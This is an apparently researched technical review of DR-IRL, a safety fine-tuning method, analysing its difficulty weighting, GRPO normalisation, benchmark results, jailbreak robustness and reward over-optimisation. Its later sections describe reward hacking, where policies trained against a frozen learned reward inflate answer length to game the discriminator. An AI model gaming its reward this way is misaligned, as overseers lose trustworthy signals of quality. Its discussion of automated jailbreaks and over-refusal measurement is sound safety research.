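Cheng and colleagues give conflicting answers on whether scaling the reward by difficulty helps with rare hazards. Just after defining the data term, they write that a larger value marks an easier prompt with less uncertainty. But later they write that the scaling concentrates training on the most challenging, long-tail cases.

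The confusion probably comes from the method they adapted. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DAMA*, wanted to stop models that answer questions about images from describing things that aren't there. They trained on preference pairs, and their $\delta$ measured how much better the preferred answer matched the image than the rejected one, so a large $\delta$ meant the two answers were easy to tell apart. They multiplied $\beta$ in direct preference optimisation by the coefficient, so that training on an easy pair kept the model closer to the reference model and was less likely to overfit.

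DR-IRL keeps the ratio of sigmoids but changes its input and the term it multiplies. Its $\delta$ is the distance between the demonstration and the policy's current answer. If the policy responds to the card request with a phishing guide, the two answers are easy to tell apart, but the policy clearly hasn't learned to refuse. The coefficient multiplies the advantage instead of $\beta$, so a large value weakens the reference model's constraint on the policy, whereas in DAMA it strengthened it. The formula therefore supports the second description, in which a large coefficient marks a prompt that is still hard for the policy.

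A prompt counts as "hard" only in the sense that the answer is unlike the demonstration. A sensible reply to the remark about rural children has little in common with the demonstrated "language barrier" excuse, so the prompt gets a large coefficient, and training pushes more strongly towards whatever the reward model learned from the excuse.

The model term lost more of its original meaning when DR-IRL adapted it. Lu and colleagues compared the latest batch's reward gap with a running average from earlier batches, which shows whether the model has recently become better at separating good answers from bad ones. DR-IRL compares a category's average gap with the same average calculated without outliers. The model term is therefore 1 whether every gap in a category is 0.2 or 5. It measures how lopsided the outliers are and barely reflects how well the model has learned.

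This also undermines Cheng and colleagues' reason for multiplying the terms. They say the product emphasises a prompt only when its content is hard and the model is uncertain about it. But the model term is the same for every prompt in a category, so it can't single out individual prompts.

### Why the scaling can't favour rare categories

The formula does not adjust for how rare or how serious a harm is. It uses each category's own mean as the reference point, so the data terms in each category average almost exactly 1 (between 0.99 and 1, if the cosines lie between 0 and 1). With 9,500 fraud prompts and 500 self-harm prompts, fraud would still have about 95% of the total weight after scaling.

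The scaling also doesn't help a category in which the policy does badly on every prompt. Suppose every self-harm prompt has a difference of 0.8 and every fraud prompt has a difference of 0.1. The policy is much further from the demonstrations on self-harm, but each prompt's difference equals its category's mean, so every data term is 1. Dividing by the mean over both categories instead, with equal numbers of prompts in each, would give data terms of 1.13 for self-harm and 0.86 for fraud.

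Model terms can differ between categories, but the difference depends on outliers in the reward gaps, not on the number of prompts. In DR-IRL, only the balanced dataset gives rare categories more weight.

The coefficient could still help with a rare kind of request inside a category, such as a veiled question about self-harm among open ones. If 50 of 1,000 prompts are veiled, the policy's answers to them are as different from the demonstrations as possible, and the category mean is 0.4, the veiled prompts' share of the weight rises from 5% to about 6%. This correction is small and applies only to hazards already in the dataset.

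### What the ablations found

Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the full coefficient, with each term removed alone, and with both removed. Removing both terms lowered the StrongReject score by about 4 points (roughly 8 in another version of the paper). Removing the data term alone mainly worsened refusals on WildChat and XSTest, while removing the model term alone mainly made scores on general knowledge and school mathematics fluctuate.

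The formula does not easily explain the result for the model term. In the example with gaps of 1.8 and 2.0, removing the term would raise all of a category's advantages by about 3%. A change that small is unlikely to affect a model's arithmetic, so the fluctuations may just be differences between training runs.

They also compared the product with a weighted sum of the two terms, and the product did better. But they rescaled each term to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, so the test changed the range and average size of the weights as well as the rule for combining the terms. Some prompts could lose nearly all their weight under the sum, whereas the product always leaves a prompt most of its weight. Rescaling also lowers the average weight, which makes the penalty relatively stronger.

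Finally, they added the coefficient to DPO and PPO. DPO has no advantage term to multiply, so the coefficient presumably weights each pair's loss. Higher scores are better on all three tests.

| Training | Llama: StrongReject | Llama: XSTest | Llama: WildChat | Qwen: StrongReject | Qwen: XSTest | Qwen: WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.5054 | 86.0% | 54.79% | 0.5026 | 69.0% | 66.21% |
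| DPO with coefficient | 0.5826 | 89.2% | 58.63% | 0.5718 | 79.5% | 71.20% |
| PPO | 0.6902 | 90.0% | 57.88% | 0.5604 | 88.5% | 69.10% |
| PPO with coefficient | 0.7724 | 93.3% | 62.45% | 0.6402 | 92.5% | 73.40% |

The coefficient improved every score, with gains of between 7 and 8 points on StrongReject. Cheng and colleagues write that the effect is strongest with GRPO, but their comparison of plain GRPO with DR-IRL also changes the reward model. The ablation, which isolates the coefficient better, shows a smaller gain for GRPO than for the other two methods.

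These improvements are large for coefficients that differ so little between prompts, and the baseline scores are too unstable for the improvements to be accepted without further checks. Another version of the paper reports a StrongReject score of 0.538 instead of 0.690 for PPO on Llama, a difference almost twice the gain from adding the coefficient. A useful control would be to shuffle the coefficients among the prompts in each category. If the shuffled coefficients worked as well, the gain would not be due to difficulty.

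### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO already weights prompts unequally before the hardness coefficient is applied, because it divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Questions that are almost always answered right or almost always answered wrong have a small standard deviation, so they get more weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a question-level difficulty bias. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes both this division and the division by answer length. In the paper's mathematics experiments, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter.

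*MCPO* (2026) appears to find the opposite, that GRPO gives most weight to questions of medium difficulty and little to very easy or very hard ones. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a formula that reconciles the two. When $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group are right and the rest wrong, the size of the update is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

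which is the standard deviation itself. Without the division, it is proportional to the square of this number. In a group of eight, an even split gives 0.50 with the division and 0.25 without it, and a single wrong answer gives 0.33 and 0.11. GRPO thus favours evenly split groups, as *MCPO* describes, but less strongly than it would without the division. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of the update that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

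When safety lapses are rare, a bigger problem is that all the answers in a group often agree. Suppose a policy refuses a request 95% of the time, and a classifier marks each answer as safe or unsafe. About 66% of groups of eight would contain no harmful answer, so all their advantages would be zero, and multiplying them by a coefficient would not change that. With groups of 64, the figure falls to 4%. Bay and Yearick recommend about 69 answers for a prompt with this refusal rate, compared with 11 for one where safe and unsafe answers are equally likely. *DARE* (2026) addresses the same problem in mathematics by giving hard prompts extra computation for exploring different answers.

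Even when a harmful answer appears, GRPO tends to penalise it too little. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports this for wrong answers to easy prompts, and finds that right answers to hard prompts get too little credit. In the example, groups with at least one harmful answer contain 85% refusals on average, so a harmful answer looks more common than it is under a policy that refuses 95% of the time. The paper proposes adjusting the advantages using rewards from earlier in training, which DR-IRL's coefficient does not use.

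DR-IRL's rewards are continuous, so the rewards within a group rarely tie exactly, and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examines this effect in recommendation systems. With eight answers and right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes the relative weight of groups by a factor of at most 1.51, but when the reward is an average of 40 people's votes, it can magnify one person's vote fortyfold. In one run, the policy's divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Controlling output length prevented such a rise in a different model, so the authors regard this run as a worst case.

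The hardness coefficient has little effect compared with this. In the earlier example of four very different answers and four nearly identical refusals, the division cancelled a twentyfold difference in spread. If the first group has a data term of 1.15 and the second 0.88, the first counts 1.3 times as much as the second. Without the division, it would count 26 times as much.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to keep dividing by the standard deviation. It proves that a prompt's reward variance limits how sharply its objective can curve, so the division produces larger steps where the objective is flat and smaller ones where a large step could overshoot. In tests on mathematics, the division helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model but made no statistically distinguishable difference at 7 billion parameters, about the size of the models in DR-IRL.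 The proof also assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer, whereas a harmful request has many acceptable refusals.

### Other ways to weight by difficulty

Most recent work on difficulty weighting is about mathematics, where a program can check each answer and the share of right answers shows how hard a question is. *GRPO-LEAD* (2025) multiplies the advantage by a weight that rises as this share falls, so a rare correct answer to a hard question has more influence. *Harder Is Better* (2026) first evens out the update sizes that GRPO produces and then gives question $s$ the weight

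$$\lambda_s = B\,\frac{e^{-\bar r_s/T}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\bar r_{s'}/T}}$$

where $\bar r_s$ is its mean reward, $B$ the number of questions in the batch and $T$ a setting that controls the strength. With two questions, mean rewards of 0.2 and 0.8, and $T = 0.5$, the weights are 1.54 and 0.46. That is a much wider spread than DR-IRL allows, and the developer can adjust it.

This formula would not work with DR-IRL's reward models, because their scores have no common zero, so a low mean reward doesn't show that a prompt is hard. The data term avoids this problem by using text similarity. But a developer with a reliable safety classifier could measure difficulty more directly, as the share of sampled answers that the classifier marks as harmful. A good answer would then not count as a failure just for differing from the demonstration.

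In *DARO*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) criticise many weighting schemes for being static, since a weight that suits a weak model may not suit a stronger one. They adjust the weight of each difficulty level during training. DR-IRL recalculates its coefficients for each batch, but its formula brings them closer together as the policy improves. If all the differences in the earlier example halve, the data terms go from 1.15 and 0.88 to 1.09 and 0.93.

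### Giving rare domains more weight

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, do what DR-IRL's coefficient can't do, which is to weight a prompt by how rare its domain is. They multiply each reward by

$$w = \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{p_d}\right)$$

where $p_d$ is the share of training prompts from domain $d$. A second weight is inversely proportional to the share of right answers to the prompt. They leave out the division by the standard deviation, because it would cancel any factor applied to all the rewards in a group. DR-IRL avoids the cancellation by multiplying after the division.

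They trained small models on 4,000 examples from four domains: mathematics, film reviews, factual questions and science questions. In each run, one domain supplied 75% of the examples and the others about 8% each, so an example from a rare domain had about three times the weight of one from the common domain. The table shows average accuracy over five tests and all four skewed datasets.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama3.2-1B |
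|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.17 | 64.97 | 26.29 |
| Dr. GRPO | 47.14 | 64.85 | 25.97 |
| Difficulty weights only | 46.05 | 64.73 | 27.88 |
| Domain weights only | 45.91 | 64.99 | 26.98 |
| Both | 47.80 | 64.92 | 27.94 |

Difficulty weights alone beat plain GRPO on only one of the three models, where they accounted for nearly all of the gain from using both weights. Using both weights helped on two models and made no difference on the third. The largest gain was on a different model, Qwen3-0.6B. When factual questions dominated its training data, its accuracy on film reviews rose from 57.9% with GRPO to 82.6% with both weights.

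These results suggest that difficulty weighting is not a dependable substitute for correcting imbalance directly. However, they come from small models rewarded for exactly matching a known answer, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the method works with learned rewards. The method also needs a domain label for every prompt, which DR-IRL already has.

Weighting by domain may still correct only part of a severe imbalance. With the 14-to-1 ratio of financial crime to self-harm examples in BeaverTails, the logarithmic formula would make each self-harm example count about twice as much as a financial one, so the financial category would still have about seven times the total weight of self-harm. Weights of $1/p_d$ would make the totals equal, but in tests by Zhou and colleagues they scored about one point lower on average than the logarithmic weights.

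## How safe and how useful are the trained models?

Cheng and colleagues trained two open-weight models with DR-IRL, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B. Both could already follow instructions and decline many harmful requests, so the experiment measures what further safety training adds. The researchers compared DR-IRL on eight tests with nine alternatives, including the models as released.

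### What the eight tests measure

| Test | What the model gets | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | Harmful requests in disguise | Refusing, or giving an answer of little use |
| XSTest | Harmful requests without a disguise | Refusing |
| WildChat | Highly toxic prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT | Refusing |
| Stereotype | Questions about social groups from Do-Not-Answer | Refusing |
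| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | Correct answers |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions altered to cause mistakes | Correct answers |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | Correct answers |
| HHH | Pairs of answers | Picking the more helpful, honest or harmless one |

The scoring of the first four follows *STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For StrongReject, GPT-4o grades how readily each answer complies with the request and how much help it gives. The reported score is one minus that grade, averaged over two ways of disguising a request. Cheng and colleagues give only this average, which can hide a weakness against one of the disguises. *STAIR*'s Llama model, for example, scored 0.97 against one and 0.79 against the other.

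On the other three safety tests, GPT-4 decides whether the model refused, and a partial refusal counts as a refusal. An answer that declines part of a request and helps with the rest could therefore pass.

### The strongest baseline

STAIR, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, teaches a model to reason about risks before it answers. They argued that models trained to refuse by reflex fail once a disguise gets them past the opening words of a refusal. They first fine-tuned each model on reasoning written by GPT-4o. The model then explored many lines of reasoning for each prompt, branching at every step, and rated its own final answers for safety $S$ and helpfulness $H$, both between −1 and 1. The reward was

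$$R = S \cdot H + 2S$$

For the card request, a bare refusal with $S = 1$ and $H = -1$ gets a reward of 1. A refusal with useful advice on protecting cards might have $H = 0.5$ and get 2.5. A working phishing guide, with $S = -1$ and $H = 1$, gets −3, and a useless guide gets −1. Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one, and every safe answer has a higher reward than every unsafe one.

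The researchers used direct preference optimisation to make the better reasoning steps more probable, and repeated the cycle three times. Half of the 50,000 examples in their dataset were ordinary requests, included to keep the models helpful. DR-IRL's dataset has no such requests.

Cheng and colleagues evidently copied most of their baseline scores from Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper. All 112 scores in the main table for the untrained models, STAIR and five other methods match that paper's figures exactly. Reusing published results is common, but it makes the comparison less controlled. Cheng and colleagues write that all methods had the same training budget unless otherwise specified, yet it is hard to see how training on 7,000 harmful instructions matched the budget of methods that used 50,000 mixed examples.

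### The main results

The table shows results from two safety tests and one usefulness test. "GRPO" means GRPO on STAIR's dataset with a conventional reward. "IRL" means GRPO with the seven category reward models. "DR-IRL" adds the hardness coefficient to "IRL".

| Training | Llama: StrongReject | Llama: WildChat | Llama: GSM8K | Qwen: StrongReject | Qwen: WildChat | Qwen: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
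| None | 0.4054 | 47.94% | 85.60% | 0.3808 | 47.49% | 87.49% |
| STAIR | 0.8798 | 69.86% | 87.64% | 0.8486 | 80.56% | 85.75% |
| GRPO | 0.8105 | 55.61% | 82.37% | 0.5155 | 56.11% | 82.87% |
| IRL | 0.8917 | 67.54% | 87.13% | 0.5960 | 72.04% | 87.13% |
| DR-IRL | 0.9361 | 74.21% | 88.10% | 0.8798 | 81.53% | 89.70% |

DR-IRL training cut the average harmfulness grade of Llama's answers on StrongReject from 0.59 to 0.06. Both models also refused far more of the toxic WildChat prompts after training.

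The lead over STAIR is less certain. Cheng and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these scores, but the number of test prompts sets a minimum for the uncertainty. With the 219 WildChat prompts that Zhang and colleagues used, a refusal rate of 74% has a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 80%, which includes STAIR's 70%. On Qwen, the two methods differ by about two WildChat prompts. On XSTest, they tie at 99% on Llama, and STAIR leads by half a percentage point on Qwen.

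STAIR can also score higher on StrongReject if it uses more computation per answer. When Zhang and colleagues had their Llama model write several candidates for each reasoning step and keep the best, its score rose to 0.9391, slightly above DR-IRL's. DR-IRL reaches about the same score without that search, which is a practical advantage for developers whose models answer many requests.

Neither model lost ability on the four tests of usefulness, whereas ordinary supervised fine-tuning on Zhang and colleagues' data cut Llama's GSM8K score from 85.6% to 72.0%. DR-IRL raised GSM8K scores by two to three points, although its training instructions contain no mathematics. The gain on Llama is about 33 of the test's 1,319 problems, which is just within what chance could produce. The increases on AdvGLUE, of 12 points for Llama and 9 for Qwen, are harder to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues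 credit step-by-step reasoning for STAIR's similar gains on that test, and the short drafts in DR-IRL's demonstrations may have had the same effect.

### Results by harm category and under attack

Cheng and colleagues also measured how often five of the models refused prompts from each of the seven harm categories. They write that DR-IRL had the highest refusal rate in every category, on both Llama and Qwen. In the chart's caption, they describe DR-IRL's rates more cautiously as "higher or competitive". They don't print the rates.

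DR-IRL is meant to help most with neglected harms, and these rates come closest to testing whether it does. But Cheng and colleagues don't report how many examples of each category the baselines' training data contained. They also leave the IRL model out of the chart, so readers can't tell whether the hardness coefficient helped some categories more than others.

The DR-IRL paper also tested Llama against three automated methods for getting around refusals. Against two of them, the model trained with DR-IRL refused far more often than the untrained model and more often than the one trained with STAIR. Against the third, it did barely better than the untrained model, and about four attacks in ten succeeded. *SRMIR* (Cheng and Cao, 2025), which describes the first version of the method, reports a similar result. It used the third kind of attack on four older models, three times each, and 37%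 to 41% of the attacks succeeded after training, compared with 48% to 52% before. SRMIR had no hardness coefficient, so the coefficient may add little protection against this kind of attack.

### Which part of the method produces the gain?

The last three rows of the results table add DR-IRL's parts in two steps.

| Step | Llama: StrongReject | Qwen: StrongReject | Llama: WildChat | Qwen: WildChat |
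|---|---|---|---|---|
| From GRPO to IRL | +8.1 points | +8.1 points | +11.9 points | +15.9 points |
| From IRL to DR-IRL | +4.4 points | +28.4 points | +6.7 points | +9.5 points |

The GRPO and IRL models differ in their training data as well as their reward. The GRPO model trained on STAIR's dataset, while the IRL model trained on the balanced set of harmful instructions with short drafts of reasoning. These drafts alone might account for much of the IRL model's gain. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on GPT-4o's reasoning, before any preference training, it scored 0.65 on StrongReject, compared with 0.47 after fine-tuning on ordinary answers. For Qwen, the scores were 0.74 and 0.50.

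With Llama, DR-IRL scores 12.6 points higher than GRPO. By a rough calculation, the coefficient accounts for 4.4 of these points, and having seven reward models instead of one accounts for about 1.8. If the effects add up, the other 6.3 points come from some mixture of IRL, the new instructions and the drafts.

The most useful missing comparison is supervised fine-tuning on DR-IRL's own demonstrations. The table has a row for supervised fine-tuning, but its scores come from Zhang and colleagues, who used different data, so the experiment doesn't compare IRL with plain imitation. If a Llama model fine-tuned only to imitate the 7,000 demonstrations also scored about 0.89, the reward models would not have improved the score.

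### The jump on Qwen

On Qwen, the hardness coefficient accounts for more than three quarters of the StrongReject gain over GRPO. This is surprising because the coefficient usually changes a prompt's weight by less than a quarter, and Cheng and colleagues don't explain the large effect. When they added the same coefficient to PPO on Qwen, the score rose by only 8 points.

Cheng and colleagues' test of different ways to combine the coefficient's two terms makes the jump more puzzling. Qwen scored 0.8798 with the product and 0.8583 with an equally weighted sum, which gives prompts quite different weights. Both scores are far above the 0.5960 of the model without a coefficient. If two formulas this different work almost equally well, the exact weights probably matter little, and something else may have differed between the runs. For instance, they tuned a constant that multiplies the advantages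 but don't specify whether the IRL run on Qwen used it.

The gain was also much smaller on smaller models. On versions of Llama and Qwen with 3 billion parameters, DR-IRL beat GRPO by 4 to 5 points on StrongReject, compared with 36 points on Qwen-2-7B. (The paper calls these models Llama-3.1-3B and Qwen-2-3B, but neither release included a model of that size. The researchers probably used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B.)

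A copying error is also possible, because STAIR's score on Llama is also 0.8798. The match may be a coincidence, but until someone repeats the Qwen run, the 4-point gain on Llama is a better guide to what the coefficient can do.

### An over-refusal test without its harmless questions

Over-refusal is the obvious risk for a model trained almost entirely on refusals. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a test to find models that refuse safe requests because they resemble unsafe ones. One version of Llama 2, for example, wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question "not meaningful". The paper attributes such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words.

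In DR-IRL's results, however, a higher XSTest score means more refusals. Zhang and colleagues used only the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which the original test includes for contrast. Cheng and colleagues cite Zhang's protocol and reproduce the scores, so they almost certainly used the same prompts. DR-IRL's 99% on Llama therefore means the model refused nearly all harmful requests, but it doesn't measure how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound harmful.

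A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all four safety tests but fail the other four. However, a model that refused only questions containing alarming words could do well on all eight, because arithmetic problems and factual questions rarely contain such words.

DR-IRL's main table omits two tests that might have revealed the problem, both of which Zhang and colleagues used. One is AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to open-ended requests with GPT-4's. Supervised fine-tuning cut Llama's win rate on it from 26% to 9%, while STAIR raised it to 39%. Cheng and colleagues list AlpacaEval among their benchmarks but give no result for it in the table.

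The other test, InfoFlow, checks whether a model understands when sharing private information is appropriate. Its score is a correlation, so 1 is the best possible. SACPO, a form of preference training with a limit on harm, scored 0.05 on InfoFlow with Llama, down from 0.42 for the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall partly to refusing harmless questions about privacy. Yet in Cheng and colleagues' table, the same SACPO model beats the untrained model on seven of the eight tests and does badly only on SimpleQA. DR-IRL could have a similar weakness that the table doesn't show.

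This gap would take little work to close. Cheng and colleagues plan to release the finished models through a rate-limited online service, so another group could test them on XSTest's safe prompts without retraining anything.

Refusal is also a questionable measure of safety for some of the remaining prompts. A judge looking for refusals could give a low score to a reply that explains why a stereotype is wrong. Zhang and colleagues selected the WildChat prompts with OpenAI's moderation service, which flags messages about self-harm as well as abuse. If any of these prompts came from people in distress, a curt refusal would score higher than a supportive answer.

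### Questions in both the training data and the tests

Some of DR-IRL's training instructions come from Do-Not-Answer, as does the stereotype test. One of the seven training categories, unfairness and discrimination, covers the same subject as the test. Cheng and colleagues don't mention removing the test questions from the training data. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, say they excluded disguised prompts from sources used in their evaluation.

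If the test questions were in the training data, DR-IRL's 98.87% on Llama would partly reflect memorization. This would have a limited effect on the comparison, because the untrained Llama already refused 87% of these questions and STAIR refused 97%. Overlap could matter more for the refusal rates by category, since Cheng and colleagues don't describe how they separated that test set from the training instructions.

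StrongReject and WildChat come from other sources, so results on them are better evidence that the models learned to refuse new requests. Retraining without any Do-Not-Answer questions would show how much the stereotype score depends on overlap.

### Scores that do not fit together

DR-IRL's XSTest score on Llama is 99.00% in the main table but 97.87% in the table comparing one reward model with seven. The StrongReject, WildChat and stereotype scores are the same in both tables, so they apparently describe the same model.

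The two XSTest scores can't both come from counting refusals on the same prompts. Every XSTest score in the main table is a multiple of half a point, as expected with 200 prompts, but to score 97.87% the model would have to refuse 195.74 of them.

The stereotype scores have a similar problem. All of Zhang and colleagues' figures correspond to whole numbers of refusals out of 95 questions (96.84%, for example, is 92 out of 95), but none of the six figures for GRPO, IRL and DR-IRL do. DR-IRL's 98.87% on Llama is slightly below 94 out of 95 (98.95%), and no average over ten or fewer runs on 95 questions would produce it either. Cheng and colleagues may have used a different set of questions or a different way of scoring. If so, small differences between their new models and the copied baselines mean little.

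The plain GRPO scores are also odd, because the Llama and Qwen models differ by exactly 0.50 points on five of the eight tests (WildChat, stereotype, SimpleQA, AdvGLUE and GSM8K). On HHH they differ by 2.39 points, and so do the two IRL models. Separate training runs on different models would be very unlikely to produce such regular gaps. The paper doesn't explain them, and only the models' raw answers could show whether they come from a mistake in compiling the table.

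The length of training is also unclear. Cheng and colleagues report four to six passes through the data and about 50,000 update steps. With 7,000 instructions and 32 per step, six passes take only about 1,300 steps. *SRMIR* describes more than 10,000 examples per category, but even with 70,000 instructions, six passes would take only about 13,000 steps. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which figure is right.

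DR-IRL probably does have an effect, because the improvements over the untrained models are much larger than any of these discrepancies. But the discrepancies are about as large as many of the differences between DR-IRL and its closest rivals, so the ranking at the top of the table is unreliable.

### What can small models from 2024 show?

Meta and Alibaba released Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B in mid-2024. The leading systems of late 2026 are much more capable, reason at length and use tools to carry out long tasks.

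Larger models were also weak against disguised requests, so training that fixes the problem in an 8-billion-parameter model could plausibly help them too. Zhang and colleagues ran the same StrongReject test on commercial systems in early 2025. GPT-4o scored 0.38 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31, both lower than the untrained Llama's 0.41, although both refused nearly all the same requests without a disguise.

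However, Claude 3.5 already scored 0.936 on StrongReject, the same as DR-IRL on Llama to three decimal places. A system like that has little room to improve on the test, so the test couldn't show whether DR-IRL would improve it. The two kinds of disguise also date from 2023 and 2024, so developers have had years to train against them.

Later training can also make a model less safe, even when its size stays the same. Zhang and colleagues tested four reasoning models that other groups had built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The four refused only 26% to 34% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, while Llama-3.1-8B refused 88%. A developer who applied DR-IRL and then trained the model to reason would need to test its safety again.

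The eight tests also evaluate only what a model writes. An AI agent might refuse to write a phishing email when asked directly but help with one as a small step in a long marketing task. Each of DR-IRL's demonstrations contains one request and one refusal, so they give the reward models no examples of harm that emerges over many steps.

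## How do rewards learned from demonstrations fail when a model is trained against them?

During GRPO, DR-IRL's reward models score responses from a policy that changes with every update and becomes more likely to write whatever scores well. If a reward model scores text too highly because it has some feature, training pushes the policy towards producing more of that feature.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

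*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured reward over-optimisation by letting a "gold-standard" reward model stand in for human judges. The gold model labelled the data from which a second reward model, the proxy, learned. The researchers then trained policies against the proxy and recorded both scores. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

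$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7, and is back to zero when $d$ is 7.4. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation more narrowly than this report does, as the stretch after the peak, where a higher proxy reward means a lower true one.

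The usual defence is to penalise the policy for moving away from the initial model. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the initial model but made no measurable difference to the gold score. The penalty can keep a policy from moving too far, but it doesn't make the reward more reliable within that distance. Larger policies did better overall but over-optimised about as much as smaller ones.

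Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation and found that the formula used to describe over-optimisation of separate reward models also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

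### PARED with a frozen reward

Wiliński and colleagues tested whether a reward learned from demonstrations has this weakness. Their method, PARED, trains a discriminator on eight features of each answer, including length. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 4,000 demonstrations and then trained it against the discriminators in two runs. In one run, they fitted the discriminators at the start and froze them. In the other, they kept refitting them, with half the weight on the policy's recent answers and the matching demonstrations. All other settings were the same.

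| | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean answer length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| AUC near the end of training | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original Qwen model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

AUC is the probability that the discriminator scores a random demonstration above a random answer from the policy. At 0.5, the discriminator does no better than chance. At 0.076, it scored the policy's answer above the demonstration about 92% of the time, although the policy's answers were by then nearly three times as long as the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens.

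Training against the frozen reward made the model worse than the fine-tuned model it started from, which had a win rate of 79.0%. The judge preferred the model trained with refitting to the one trained without it in 84.2% of the pairs that had a clear winner.

Because PARED's features have names, the researchers could see how length paid off. In the discriminator for adult readers, length has a weight of 2.57 and its square a weight of 2.75, with length measured in units of 2,048 tokens. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore multiplies the odds that the discriminator takes an answer for an expert's by about ten. (Length also interacts with the other features, so the true effect varies from answer to answer.)

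Refitting mattered much less in the other conditions they tried.

| Starting model | Length among the features | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the demonstrations | Yes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the demonstrations | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Without length as a feature, a frozen reward worked about as well as a refitted one. When training started from the original model, answers did not grow dramatically longer even with length as a feature, and a direct comparison of the two policies was inconclusive. The fine-tuned model's answers already resembled the demonstrations, with an AUC of 0.52 at the outset, so a discriminator fitted to them had only small and perhaps accidental differences to learn. This probably explains why the starting point mattered.

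### Does the same danger apply to DR-IRL?

DR-IRL resembles the frozen run because Cheng and colleagues don't update its reward models during GRPO. If a reward model ranks a worse response above a better one at the start, it still does so at the end, and the hardness coefficient can't correct the ranking.

DR-IRL's penalty for straying is also looser than it looks, because Cheng and colleagues periodically replace the reference model with the latest policy. Under the exact formula for the best policy, $N$ such rounds against the same reward give

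$$\pi_N(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{N r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the result of a single round with the penalty divided by $N$. In the card request example, with $\beta = 1$, the policy goes from refusing 20% of the time to 65% after one round and 93% after two. A mistaken preference would compound in the same way.

Other details suggest that DR-IRL is safer than PARED's frozen run. It starts from the original model, as PARED did in the condition where lengths stayed under control. PARED's penalty coefficient was 0.01, while DR-IRL's is 0.1, and DR-IRL also scales its advantages down to a tenth or a fifth. If the printed settings are right, DR-IRL's penalty within each round weighs 50 to 100 times as much relative to the reward as PARED's did. Any length shortcut would probably favour short answers, because the demonstrations are terse, and there is a limit to how short an answer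 can get.

DR-IRL's test results show no collapse either, since scores on mathematics and factual questions held up. PARED's experiment shows that a frozen reward learned from demonstrations can fail badly, but it doesn't prove that DR-IRL's rewards do. It was one run on one small model, with a discriminator of 44 weights. A reward model with eight billion parameters can learn many more shortcuts, and nobody can find them by reading its weights.

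Cheng and colleagues could check for this problem by repeating their ranking test with answers from the trained policy. In the original test, the reward models scored the curated refusal above the unaligned model's reply 91% of the time. If most of the trained policy's answers outscored the curated refusals, someone would need to read them to tell whether they were better refusals or had only acquired some feature that the reward models favour.

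### Recognising the author or the format

A reward model can also learn to recognise who wrote an answer, perhaps from a habitual phrase or list format. To find out how to avoid this, Sun and van der Schaar compared three ways of choosing the examples.

| Positive examples | Negative examples | What is likely to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Original model's answers | Quality, along with the author's style |
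| Demonstrations | Fine-tuned model's answers | Mostly the author's style |
| Fine-tuned model's answers | Original model's answers | Mostly what fine-tuning changed |

They expected the middle choice to be the worst, because a fine-tuned model has already learned much of what makes the demonstrations good. PARED's discriminators made the same comparison in the run that failed.

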